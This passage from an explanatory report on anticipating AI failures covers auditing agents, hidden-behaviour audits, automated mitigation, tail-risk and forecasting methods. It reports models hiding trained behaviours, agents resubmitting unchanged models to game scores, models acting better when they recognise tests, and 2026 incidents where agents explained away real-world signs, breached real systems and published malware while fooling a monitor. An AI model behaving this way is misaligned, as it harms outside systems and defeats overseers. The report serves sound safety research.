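*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) dealt with the repetition through quality-diversity search, which looks for many good answers of different kinds instead of a single best one. Suppose the staff draw a grid whose rows are kinds of harm, such as using a stray password or altering logs, and whose columns are kinds of pressure, such as a tight deadline or an impossible task. Each cell holds the highest-scoring test so far for its combination. N takes a stored test, rewrites it to suit another cell, and runs it. If the new test scores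 higher than the one already in that cell, it replaces it. A very effective password test can therefore fill only its own cell, and N has to keep working on the others.

People choose the axes of the grid. *Rainbow Teaming* used the type of risk and the style of attack. Suppose N happens to write a task that is dangerous because its setting gives contradictory signs about whether it is real. The staff's grid has no column for that, so the search might file the task under "impossible task" and discard it because an ordinary test in that cell scores higher.

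### Auditing agents

By 2025 the model doing the testing could run a whole scenario. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, that October. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to test in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools that the target can call and makes up their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript for behaviors such as deception and power-seeking, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

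Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 seeds. Several models, placed in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, a behavior Anthropic had seen before. When researchers varied the scenario, some models also tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Few people would have listed that behavior as a threat in advance. But the auditor was already investigating corporate wrongdoing because a researcher had written a seed about it.

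*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher has specified. One model works out what the behaviour involves and writes scenarios, another plays them out with the target, and a judge scores the results. To check the tool, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways and compared them with the same models without the instruction. The tool distinguished them in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The tool had found a real tendency during a test of artificial ones, although the researchers had told it to look for self-promotion.

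Later versions test more situations in more realistic ways. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents, bringing the total to 181. People who write seeds spend most of that time brainstorming, and draw on real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues. Auditing agents therefore start from problems that the staff already worried about. *ANCHOR* (2026) has the auditor play a malicious user in real-world cases, because existing auditors often refuse that role or play it badly.

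Realism matters because many models recognise tests and behave better in them. Rewriting the seeds and filtering out implausible moves by the auditor cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. But the rewritten scenarios hid the temptation among routine material, and some models never noticed it. With Petri 3.0, in May 2026, Anthropic introduced an add-on that tests the target with the instructions and software it has in actual use.

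### Looking for behaviour that someone has hidden

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured what an auditing agent finds when nobody tells it what to look for. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained the models not to admit it. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

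Using ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read summaries of Petri transcripts, it succeeded in 30.9%. The transcripts helped it identify models that deferred too much to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 runs, down from 60). Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's default seeds mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. The agent was therefore reading evidence about situations that the seed writers had considered important.

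The best tool raised success to 58.0%. It had another model write many different openings for the target to continue, so variety helped here as it did in brainstorming. Nearly all the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But people invented all 14 behaviours, so even a perfect result would not show that the agent could find a behaviour nobody had imagined.

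### Fixing failures that already have a score

A search with a reliable score can look for remedies as well as failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery and giving confident answers to questions the model could not answer. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score.

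The score came from three to five public tests. For each test b, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean over all k tests:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{new score}_b-\text{old score}_b}{1-\text{old score}_b},\qquad \text{total}=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{k}c_b\right)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but an overall score of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. When Chen and colleagues used a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

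The agents' methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not see their results and try again, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

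In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training of the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model can therefore help correct a stronger one when the capability gap is small and people have already defined the failures.

People had already named the ten failures and built tests for them, which is the part that the staff find hardest. Chen and colleagues say that without such tests the agents would have nothing to improve against. The agents also explored quite narrowly. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. That does little harm in a search for remedies, but an agent that searched for threats in the same way would miss most of them.

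Agents also sometimes tried to raise their score without improving the result. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more serious worry that, when research is hard to check, people and agents may overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

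### Estimating rare behaviour from a small sample

Some failures stay hidden only because a test is much smaller than real use. Staff might try a model on 1,000 tasks, while customers will give it millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst cases in a small set of tasks to estimate how bad the worst case will be in a larger set.

Let p be the probability that N+1 uses the stray password on a given task, which the staff can measure by running that task many times. For most tasks p is close to zero, and much of the risk comes from the few tasks where it is highest. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score ψ. If Q(n) is the score that only one task in n exceeds, then for large n the points fall roughly on a straight line:

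$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. Suppose one task in 100 has a p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds, so the worst of 10,000 tasks should have a p of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the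 new method. When the new method used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The method assumes that later requests resemble the sample, but customers find new uses for a model and attackers adapt. The staff must also specify which behaviour to count. A thousand tasks about passwords can show how often N+1 will misuse a password across a million similar tasks, but they give no information about strategies that don't involve passwords.

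Measuring a very small p takes many runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by altering the target model so that it misbehaves often, then weighting each harmful answer to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

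Testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each request once. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. But the researchers needed examples of harmful answers to build the altered model, and a judge to recognise new ones.

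### The 2026 incidents as a test

Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests, so we can compare what their developer had looked for with what the models did. Anthropic's September assessment traced the behaviour to two tendencies. The models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic had already listed both tendencies in earlier reports, which described Claude Fable 5 finding excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business and Claude Mythos Preview searching a system for users' login details.

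Anthropic had not listed the conditions that brought the two tendencies together. It had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

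The incidents were discovered largely by chance. Until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the machines had internet access, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Staff found the fourth incident only because they were collecting transcripts for METR. The UK AI Security Institute learned of its own incident from unusual network traffic. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that agents went beyond their instructions in 10 of the institute's 122 runs, and that this was more severe than the institute had anticipated.

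The Claude incidents were hard to find because they were rare, involving only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

An auditing agent could probably have found the behaviour if someone had given it the right seed. After the incidents, Anthropic used its internal auditing tool to simulate security exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. Behaviour this common in a simulation is not difficult to detect, but the rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was trying to provoke harm and the models that caused harm said, correctly, that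 the setting was fake in some way.

Nobody needed to imagine the whole incident in advance. If staff describe tasks by 20 features that may be present or absent, such as a deadline or an unreachable target, a machine can work through the 1,140 combinations of three, including ones that people would never write out. To find the incident, however, the 20 features would have to include "mixed signs of being real", which Anthropic added only after the incidents.

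Short tests might still have missed it. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible real-world harm once it had committed to its plan. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence one piece at a time judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly acknowledged this in only about 1% of its steps. Testing 1,140 combinations for ten hours each would take 11,400 hours of running time, even with only one attempt at each.

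The scorer could also have failed, so a search that produced the Mythos 5 transcript might have rated it harmless and moved on. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. People also had trouble judging the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it revised that view after a longer investigation.

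The real test machines had an open internet connection, which no simulated exercise could have revealed. Finding it required searching the test environment itself. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model look for ways out of the environment before an evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to check that the task is solvable.

### What a search needs in advance

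The score doesn't have to specify a particular failure. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) have a language model read a program, infer its developer's assumptions, and look for conditions in which they fail. In one login program, the developer gave the same error message for an unknown user and a wrong password so that outsiders could not learn who had an account. But the program took longer to respond when the user existed, so outsiders could still learn this from the response time.

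The method found and explained 39 of 50 known flaws, including 15 of the 21 that fit no general pattern older tools could search for. It produced about eight reports for each known flaw it found, though some of the other reports may have described real flaws too. The staff could use the same approach on their own plans. For example, checking the assumption that the test machine has no internet access could have prevented the Claude incidents. The approach only works for assumptions that N can infer from what the staff give it, and the scorer must still recognise when one has failed.

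A search also needs a place where the target can fail safely. On a real network, the effects of a failure can spread beyond the test. Simulation can avoid this, but Anthropic thinks models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated to simulate realistically.

Before N+1 exists, the staff can only search substitute models. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave it a simplified simulation of the attack OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did. The staff can use a substitute like this to learn what one kind of training mistake might do to N+1, but only if they have thought of that mistake.

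Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could start earlier by training a model on past generations to predict, from what people knew about each one, the failures that appeared in the next. The staff could then use its predictions to decide which tests to build before N+1 exists. But there are only a few generations to learn from, and their records contain only the failures that someone noticed.

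## How well do AI forecasters handle events without precedent?

The staff can't search N+1 for failures until it exists, but they can ask an AI forecaster for probabilities at any time. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Events without precedent are harder to forecast, and it is also harder to tell whether anyone forecasts them well.

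### From research to a probability

According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an AI forecaster is usually a leading language model inside a program that helps it do research. The staff might ask one how likely it is that a customer will report, within six months of release, that N+1 entered a system without permission.

The forecaster first searches for relevant news, company reports and data. It then looks for a base rate, the share of similar cases in which such an event happened. If customers reported an unauthorised entry after 3 of 50 comparable releases, the base rate is 6%. The forecaster adjusts this figure for how N+1 differs from those releases, such as having wider internet access. It repeats the process several times and combines the results. If five runs give 8%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 40%, the median is 12%, and the 40% estimate has little influence.

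Winning systems in the contests described in *FutureEval*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, use several research sources, combine several forecasts, correct for past over- or underconfidence, and avoid extreme probabilities. Avoiding extremes makes sense in these contests because a forecaster that gives an event a 0.1% chance loses heavily if it happens. But a forecaster that never goes below 1% gives the same answer for a risk of one in 100 and a risk of one in 10,000.

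An event without precedent has a base rate of zero, but zero can't be the right forecast because unprecedented events do happen. One old remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. No cases in 50 then becomes one in 52, or about 2%. Another remedy is to use a broader group of cases. Perhaps no coding agent has ever shut down a hospital's computers, but 10 of 50 programs with similar access have caused some kind of security breach, which gives 20%. The forecast can therefore change tenfold depending on which cases the forecaster considers similar, and past events can't be used to determine which choice is right.

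### Equal to the best people on ordinary questions

To compare forecasters, researchers often use the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

$$\text{Brier}=(p-y)^2$$

A lower score is better. A forecast of 12% scores 0.0144 if the event does not happen and 0.7744 if it does. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

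In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast about fifty events each season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, with an AI system third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by August, AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that this was the first time an AI had won.

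Luck can strongly affect results over only fifty questions. A separate contest pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. Combining more forecasts did not always help, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

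Evidence from another test, ForecastBench, is more disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, objects that the human results date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its human baseline is old. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and machines forecast the same events at the same time.

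The AI forecasters in the Metaculus contests answered questions that people had already written, such as who would win the next elections in Nepal. The staff could turn each entry on N's threat list into a question, but a threat missing from the list would get no forecast.

The staff could also ask N whether N+1 will cause a serious incident of a kind not on the list. If four of the last ten incidents were of kinds missing from earlier lists, N would have a base rate to start from. The staff could use the answer to decide how much to spend on general protections, such as limits on what N+1 can reach, although they still would not know what the incident will be.

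The staff also need forecasts that depend on their own choices, such as how likely an incident is if they give N+1 internet access and how likely it is if they don't. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

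### Growth that suddenly stops

An AI forecaster may do well until a familiar trend breaks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studies quantities that grow faster than linearly and may then change course. An epidemic grows this way until people change their behaviour or too few are left to infect. Security incidents involving AI agents could follow the same pattern, doubling every few months until a new safeguard stops them.

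The researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked their general ability by an index that combines many standard benchmarks. Each model had to forecast a number by giving five percentiles. Its 90th percentile, for example, is the value it gives a 90% chance of not being exceeded. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

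$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2dz$$

Here y is the actual number, F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be z or lower, and the last term is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each value of z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the number be z or lower?" CRPS adds up these scores over every possible z, so a lower score is again better.

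The first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. AI players played the games, so the results could not have been in any model's training data. The forecasting models received a report on the state of a game and predicted quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population at seven later points in the game.

Merrill and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the models' ability and their accuracy, which is positive if more capable models tended to forecast better and negative if they tended to forecast worse.

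| What the models forecast | Correlation of ability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy games, nearest point | +0.67 |
| Strategy games, furthest point | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | −0.59 |
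| Influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 |

Two sets of synthetic series help identify the cause. In one, an epidemic grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission. In the other, a quantity grew in a straight line and then dropped. More capable models did worse on the epidemics but better on the straight lines, even when the drop was permanent. A sudden fall therefore has to follow accelerating growth to produce the effect. If a number doubles every week and then levels off, a forecaster who assumes ten more weeks of doubling will overestimate it by a factor of 1,024. Extending a straight line produces a much smaller error.

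The influenza result fits this explanation, because even the most explosive flu epidemics in the data overshot far less than the worst measles outbreaks. The correlation for recent flu seasons was too small to distinguish from zero. Measles is the strongest of the real-world tests because the researchers used every usable state and season from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 series. They chose the house price, hyperinflation and COVID-19 data because they already knew that the trend had broken.

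More capable models also tend to be newer and trained differently, so Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model, each before and after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both greater size and further training made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse. The further training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never increased the error that much on the straight lines.

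### What went wrong in the upper tail

The more capable models accounted for the accelerating growth, which improved their short-range forecasts. In their long-range forecasts, they raised the 90th percentiles to allow for the acceleration to continue but kept the 10th percentiles close to those of weaker models. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far above the actual number.

Higher upper estimates were sometimes justified. Sixteen weeks ahead, measles cases fell below the models' 90th percentile in only 21% of series, instead of the expected 90%. Most upper estimates were therefore too low, and more capable models came closer to 90%. They still had worse average scores because their estimates were sometimes far too high, mostly in quiet seasons. If the staff would much rather prepare for too many incidents than too few, they might accept some of these errors, but an estimate thousands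 of times too high will not help them decide how many people to hire.

Yes-or-no questions hide this problem. Suppose the staff ask how many customers will report a break-in next year, and the answer turns out to be 10. Forecaster A had given an 80% chance to 10 reports and a 20% chance to 40. Forecaster B had given an 85% chance to 10 reports and a 15% chance to 1,000.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
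| Brier score for "Will there be more than 20?" | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| CRPS | 0.2² × 30 = 1.2 | 0.15² × 990 ≈ 22.3 |

B wins on the yes-or-no question because it was more confident that the number would stay low. The question treats 40 and 1,000 alike, so it does not penalise B for the extra 960 reports. B's CRPS is nearly 19 times as bad as A's.

In the strategy games too, whether more capable models did better depended on the scoring method. For quantities that were likely to fall, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' forecasts to yes-or-no forecasts, and more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.50. When the same forecasts were scored with CRPS, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.51. In the measles data, yes-or-no scoring favoured more capable models at all nine thresholds tested. ForecastBench, like most tests of AI forecasters, scores probabilities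 of yes-or-no events, so a model can do well on it and still be seriously wrong about how large an event could become.

Telling models what the numbers represent had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but saying that the numbers were consumer prices in a particular hyperinflation made no difference. Ignorance of history does not explain the hyperinflation result, because models asked directly about these episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

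Merrill and colleagues do not explain the difference between COVID-19 and hyperinflation. One possible explanation is that the models were trained on accounts of many COVID-19 waves that rose and fell within months, while a hyperinflation may last for years and end on a date that depends on a political decision. The models may also have recalled what happened in the named country instead of forecasting it. In either case, the staff cannot count on a name to help with a new kind of incident, because nobody has yet written about how such incidents end.

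The study tested models alone, not full forecasting systems, and its newest models are older than the systems that won the Metaculus Cup in September. A system that can run its own epidemic simulations might avoid the worst errors. More reasoning does not seem to be enough. In the strategy games, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that used their normal reasoning, though that figure is uncertain because the group is so small. Three of the most capable models forecast measles about as badly at long range with extended reasoning as without it.

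The staff cannot simply lower every forecast of rapid growth, because forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. Alexander says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One such surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. But a forecaster that had learned from epidemics to expect growth to stop would probably have underestimated AI progress even more.

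### How many questions would prove skill at rare events?

Suppose several unusual incidents each have a true probability of 5%. One forecaster gives 5% for every incident, and another gives 1%. The second underestimates the risk fivefold, and the staff want to know which forecaster to trust.

On each question, the better forecaster's advantage is the second forecaster's Brier score minus its own. If the incident does not happen, this is 0.01² − 0.05² = −0.0024, so the worse forecaster wins slightly. If it happens, the advantage is 0.99² − 0.95² = 0.0776. The average advantage is

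$$0.05\times0.0776-0.95\times0.0024=0.0016$$

The standard deviation, which measures how much the advantage varies between questions, is about 0.0174, nearly 11 times the average. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.0174/√n. For the average advantage to equal two standard errors, a common standard of evidence, the staff need

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.01744}{0.0016}\right)^2\approx475$$

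About 24 of the 475 incidents would happen. Even then, the result would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because the number that happen varies by chance. If the staff could write 20 such questions a year, the test would take almost 24 years, and they would have replaced N long before it ended.

If the staff only want to know whether incidents happen more often than 1% of the time, they can find out faster by counting incidents, which takes about 119 questions. Comparing Brier scores takes longer because the two forecasters would tie if incidents happened 3% of the time. The true rate is only two percentage points above 3%, compared with four above 1%, and halving the distance quadruples the number of questions needed.

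Rarer events require more questions. With the Brier score, it takes about 5,000 questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly gives a 0.5% chance from one who gives 0.1%. The questions must also be independent, and many questions about N+1 would not be. If N+1's designers made one serious mistake, it might cause ten different incidents, and a forecaster could get all ten right or wrong together.

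Average scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance of happening and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but can do no better than the base rate on the other questions, so its average Brier score is 0.125 (lower is better). A second forecaster knows only the base rate for rare events but averages 0.15 on the 50% questions, where predicting the base rate would score 0.25. Its overall score is about 0.1, so it ranks higher. A developer that chose by this ranking would pick the forecaster with no special ability to predict rare events.

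Another common measure is calibration, which is whether events given a 5% chance, for example, happen 5% of the time. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals meet to elect a pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others looks worse calibrated but is more useful.

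### Testing forecasters on the past

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. A backtest can supply hundreds of questions in a day, but information about the outcome can leak into it in several ways.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in a way that revealed the answer, and in another at least 10% were trivial to forecast for a similar reason.

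Questions written afterwards from news reports give away even more about the answer. Paleka and colleagues quote one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked unless it had happened. A backtest on the security incidents of 2026 would have the same problem. A question about whether a model would enter real companies' systems after testers told it that it was offline practically contains the answer. Surprising events are especially hard to test this way, because a specific question about one is often a sign that it occurred. The staff could add similar questions about events that did not happen, but they would have to invent events that seemed equally surprising.

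Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although that date had no special political meaning until 2021. The search engine had misdated some pages and probably ranked old pages by what people found important later. A model's training data may also cover events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o at first answered that it had no information about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in November 2023, a month after its stated cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, although it might have inferred this from earlier reports that the two were planning to meet. Testing a model only on events after its release avoids most of this problem.

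An AI forecaster may also copy people's predictions. Many test questions come from prediction markets, and a system that finds the current odds can match the crowd without any insight of its own. No such odds would exist for an incident that nobody has imagined. Test questions also reflect what their writers find interesting or easy to score. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined came from a single database of armed conflicts.

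Staff who simply hire the winner of a contest also risk getting a forecaster that was overconfident and lucky. Suppose many questions depend on who wins an election. A forecaster that treats one candidate as certain to win will do very well half the time and very badly the other half. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, some of these overconfident forecasters are likely to finish ahead of more careful ones. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess cannot decide the result.

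Simulated worlds such as the Freeciv games avoid leakage and can supply as many questions as researchers want. They also let researchers test conditional forecasts. On the real internet, the staff can give N+1 access or withhold it, and they will never see what would have happened otherwise. In Freeciv, as Alexander points out, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again. But the game's programmers decided what can happen in it, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a forecaster would anticipate a kind of event that nobody had thought of.

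## Can AI foresee new forms of misuse?

A customer can use N+1 to commit a crime even if N+1 has no harmful aims of its own. To prevent this, staff need to estimate how likely known kinds of misuse are, notice new kinds while they are still rare, and identify kinds that nobody has tried yet. AI systems already help with the first two tasks, but there is much less evidence that they can identify a new kind of misuse before anyone tries it.

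### Putting a number on a known misuse

Safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose estimating the harm itself, as the nuclear industry does. Analysts choose a scenario, such as criminals attacking small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They then estimate four quantities and multiply them:

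$$\text{yearly harm}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so P(success) is itself a product of the chances of completing each step. If criminals have a 20% chance of getting into a network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it, then a 50% chance of locking the files, they succeed 5% of the time. With 100 groups making 20 attempts each and causing $200,000 of damage per success, the yearly harm is $20 million. If access to N+1 raised the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per success by 30% each, the yearly harm would nearly triple to $57 million.

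The analysts first estimate these values for a world without AI. They then ask experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI that could solve security problems up to a given difficulty. The experts can answer for difficulty levels that no current model has reached, so the staff could use the method before N+1 exists.

### Replacing the experts with a language model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, learn one another's reasons and then revise. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a likely range and a reason for each estimate. A Delphi study can take weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues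 also tried simulated experts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security experts with different backgrounds. For each quantity, it worked out what solving the benchmark problem would involve, considered how an AI with that ability would help an attacker, and gave an estimate and a range. The simulated experts made only one round of estimates, because a second round had not noticeably improved the results. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

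On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human estimates. These errors compound because the model multiplies four quantities, so halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth. The human estimates implied much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large, but nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

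The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because the five characters were too similar. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the simulated experts did not. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less harm from an AI that could solve a harder problem, even though they were told in the prompt that it could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the ranking of problems by difficulty may be partly wrong, or that seeing all the problems together may have encouraged the human experts to give steadily rising estimates.

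For espionage by the most capable states, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI reduces the harm. They argued that AI tools could mislead skilled spies, but part of the decrease came from the ranges they gave. If an attack usually does $1 million in damage but occasionally does $20 million, the average is well above $1 million, and an estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million will underestimate it without meaning to. The staff should check for this effect before concluding that N+1 would make an attack less harmful.

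Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models' probabilities again matched the human ones well, but their counts did not. Both models also gave ransom figures that were much too low. Their written reasoning showed that four of the five simulated experts on each panel had misread the question in the same way. They multiplied the 30% chance that a victim pays by the average payment of $550,000, both listed in the instructions, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level.

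Changing the model affected the estimates more than changing the character. In the first round, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the characters had read a summary of one another's views, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Personas had greatly increased the variety of GPT-4o's product ideas, but here they did little to make the estimates independent.

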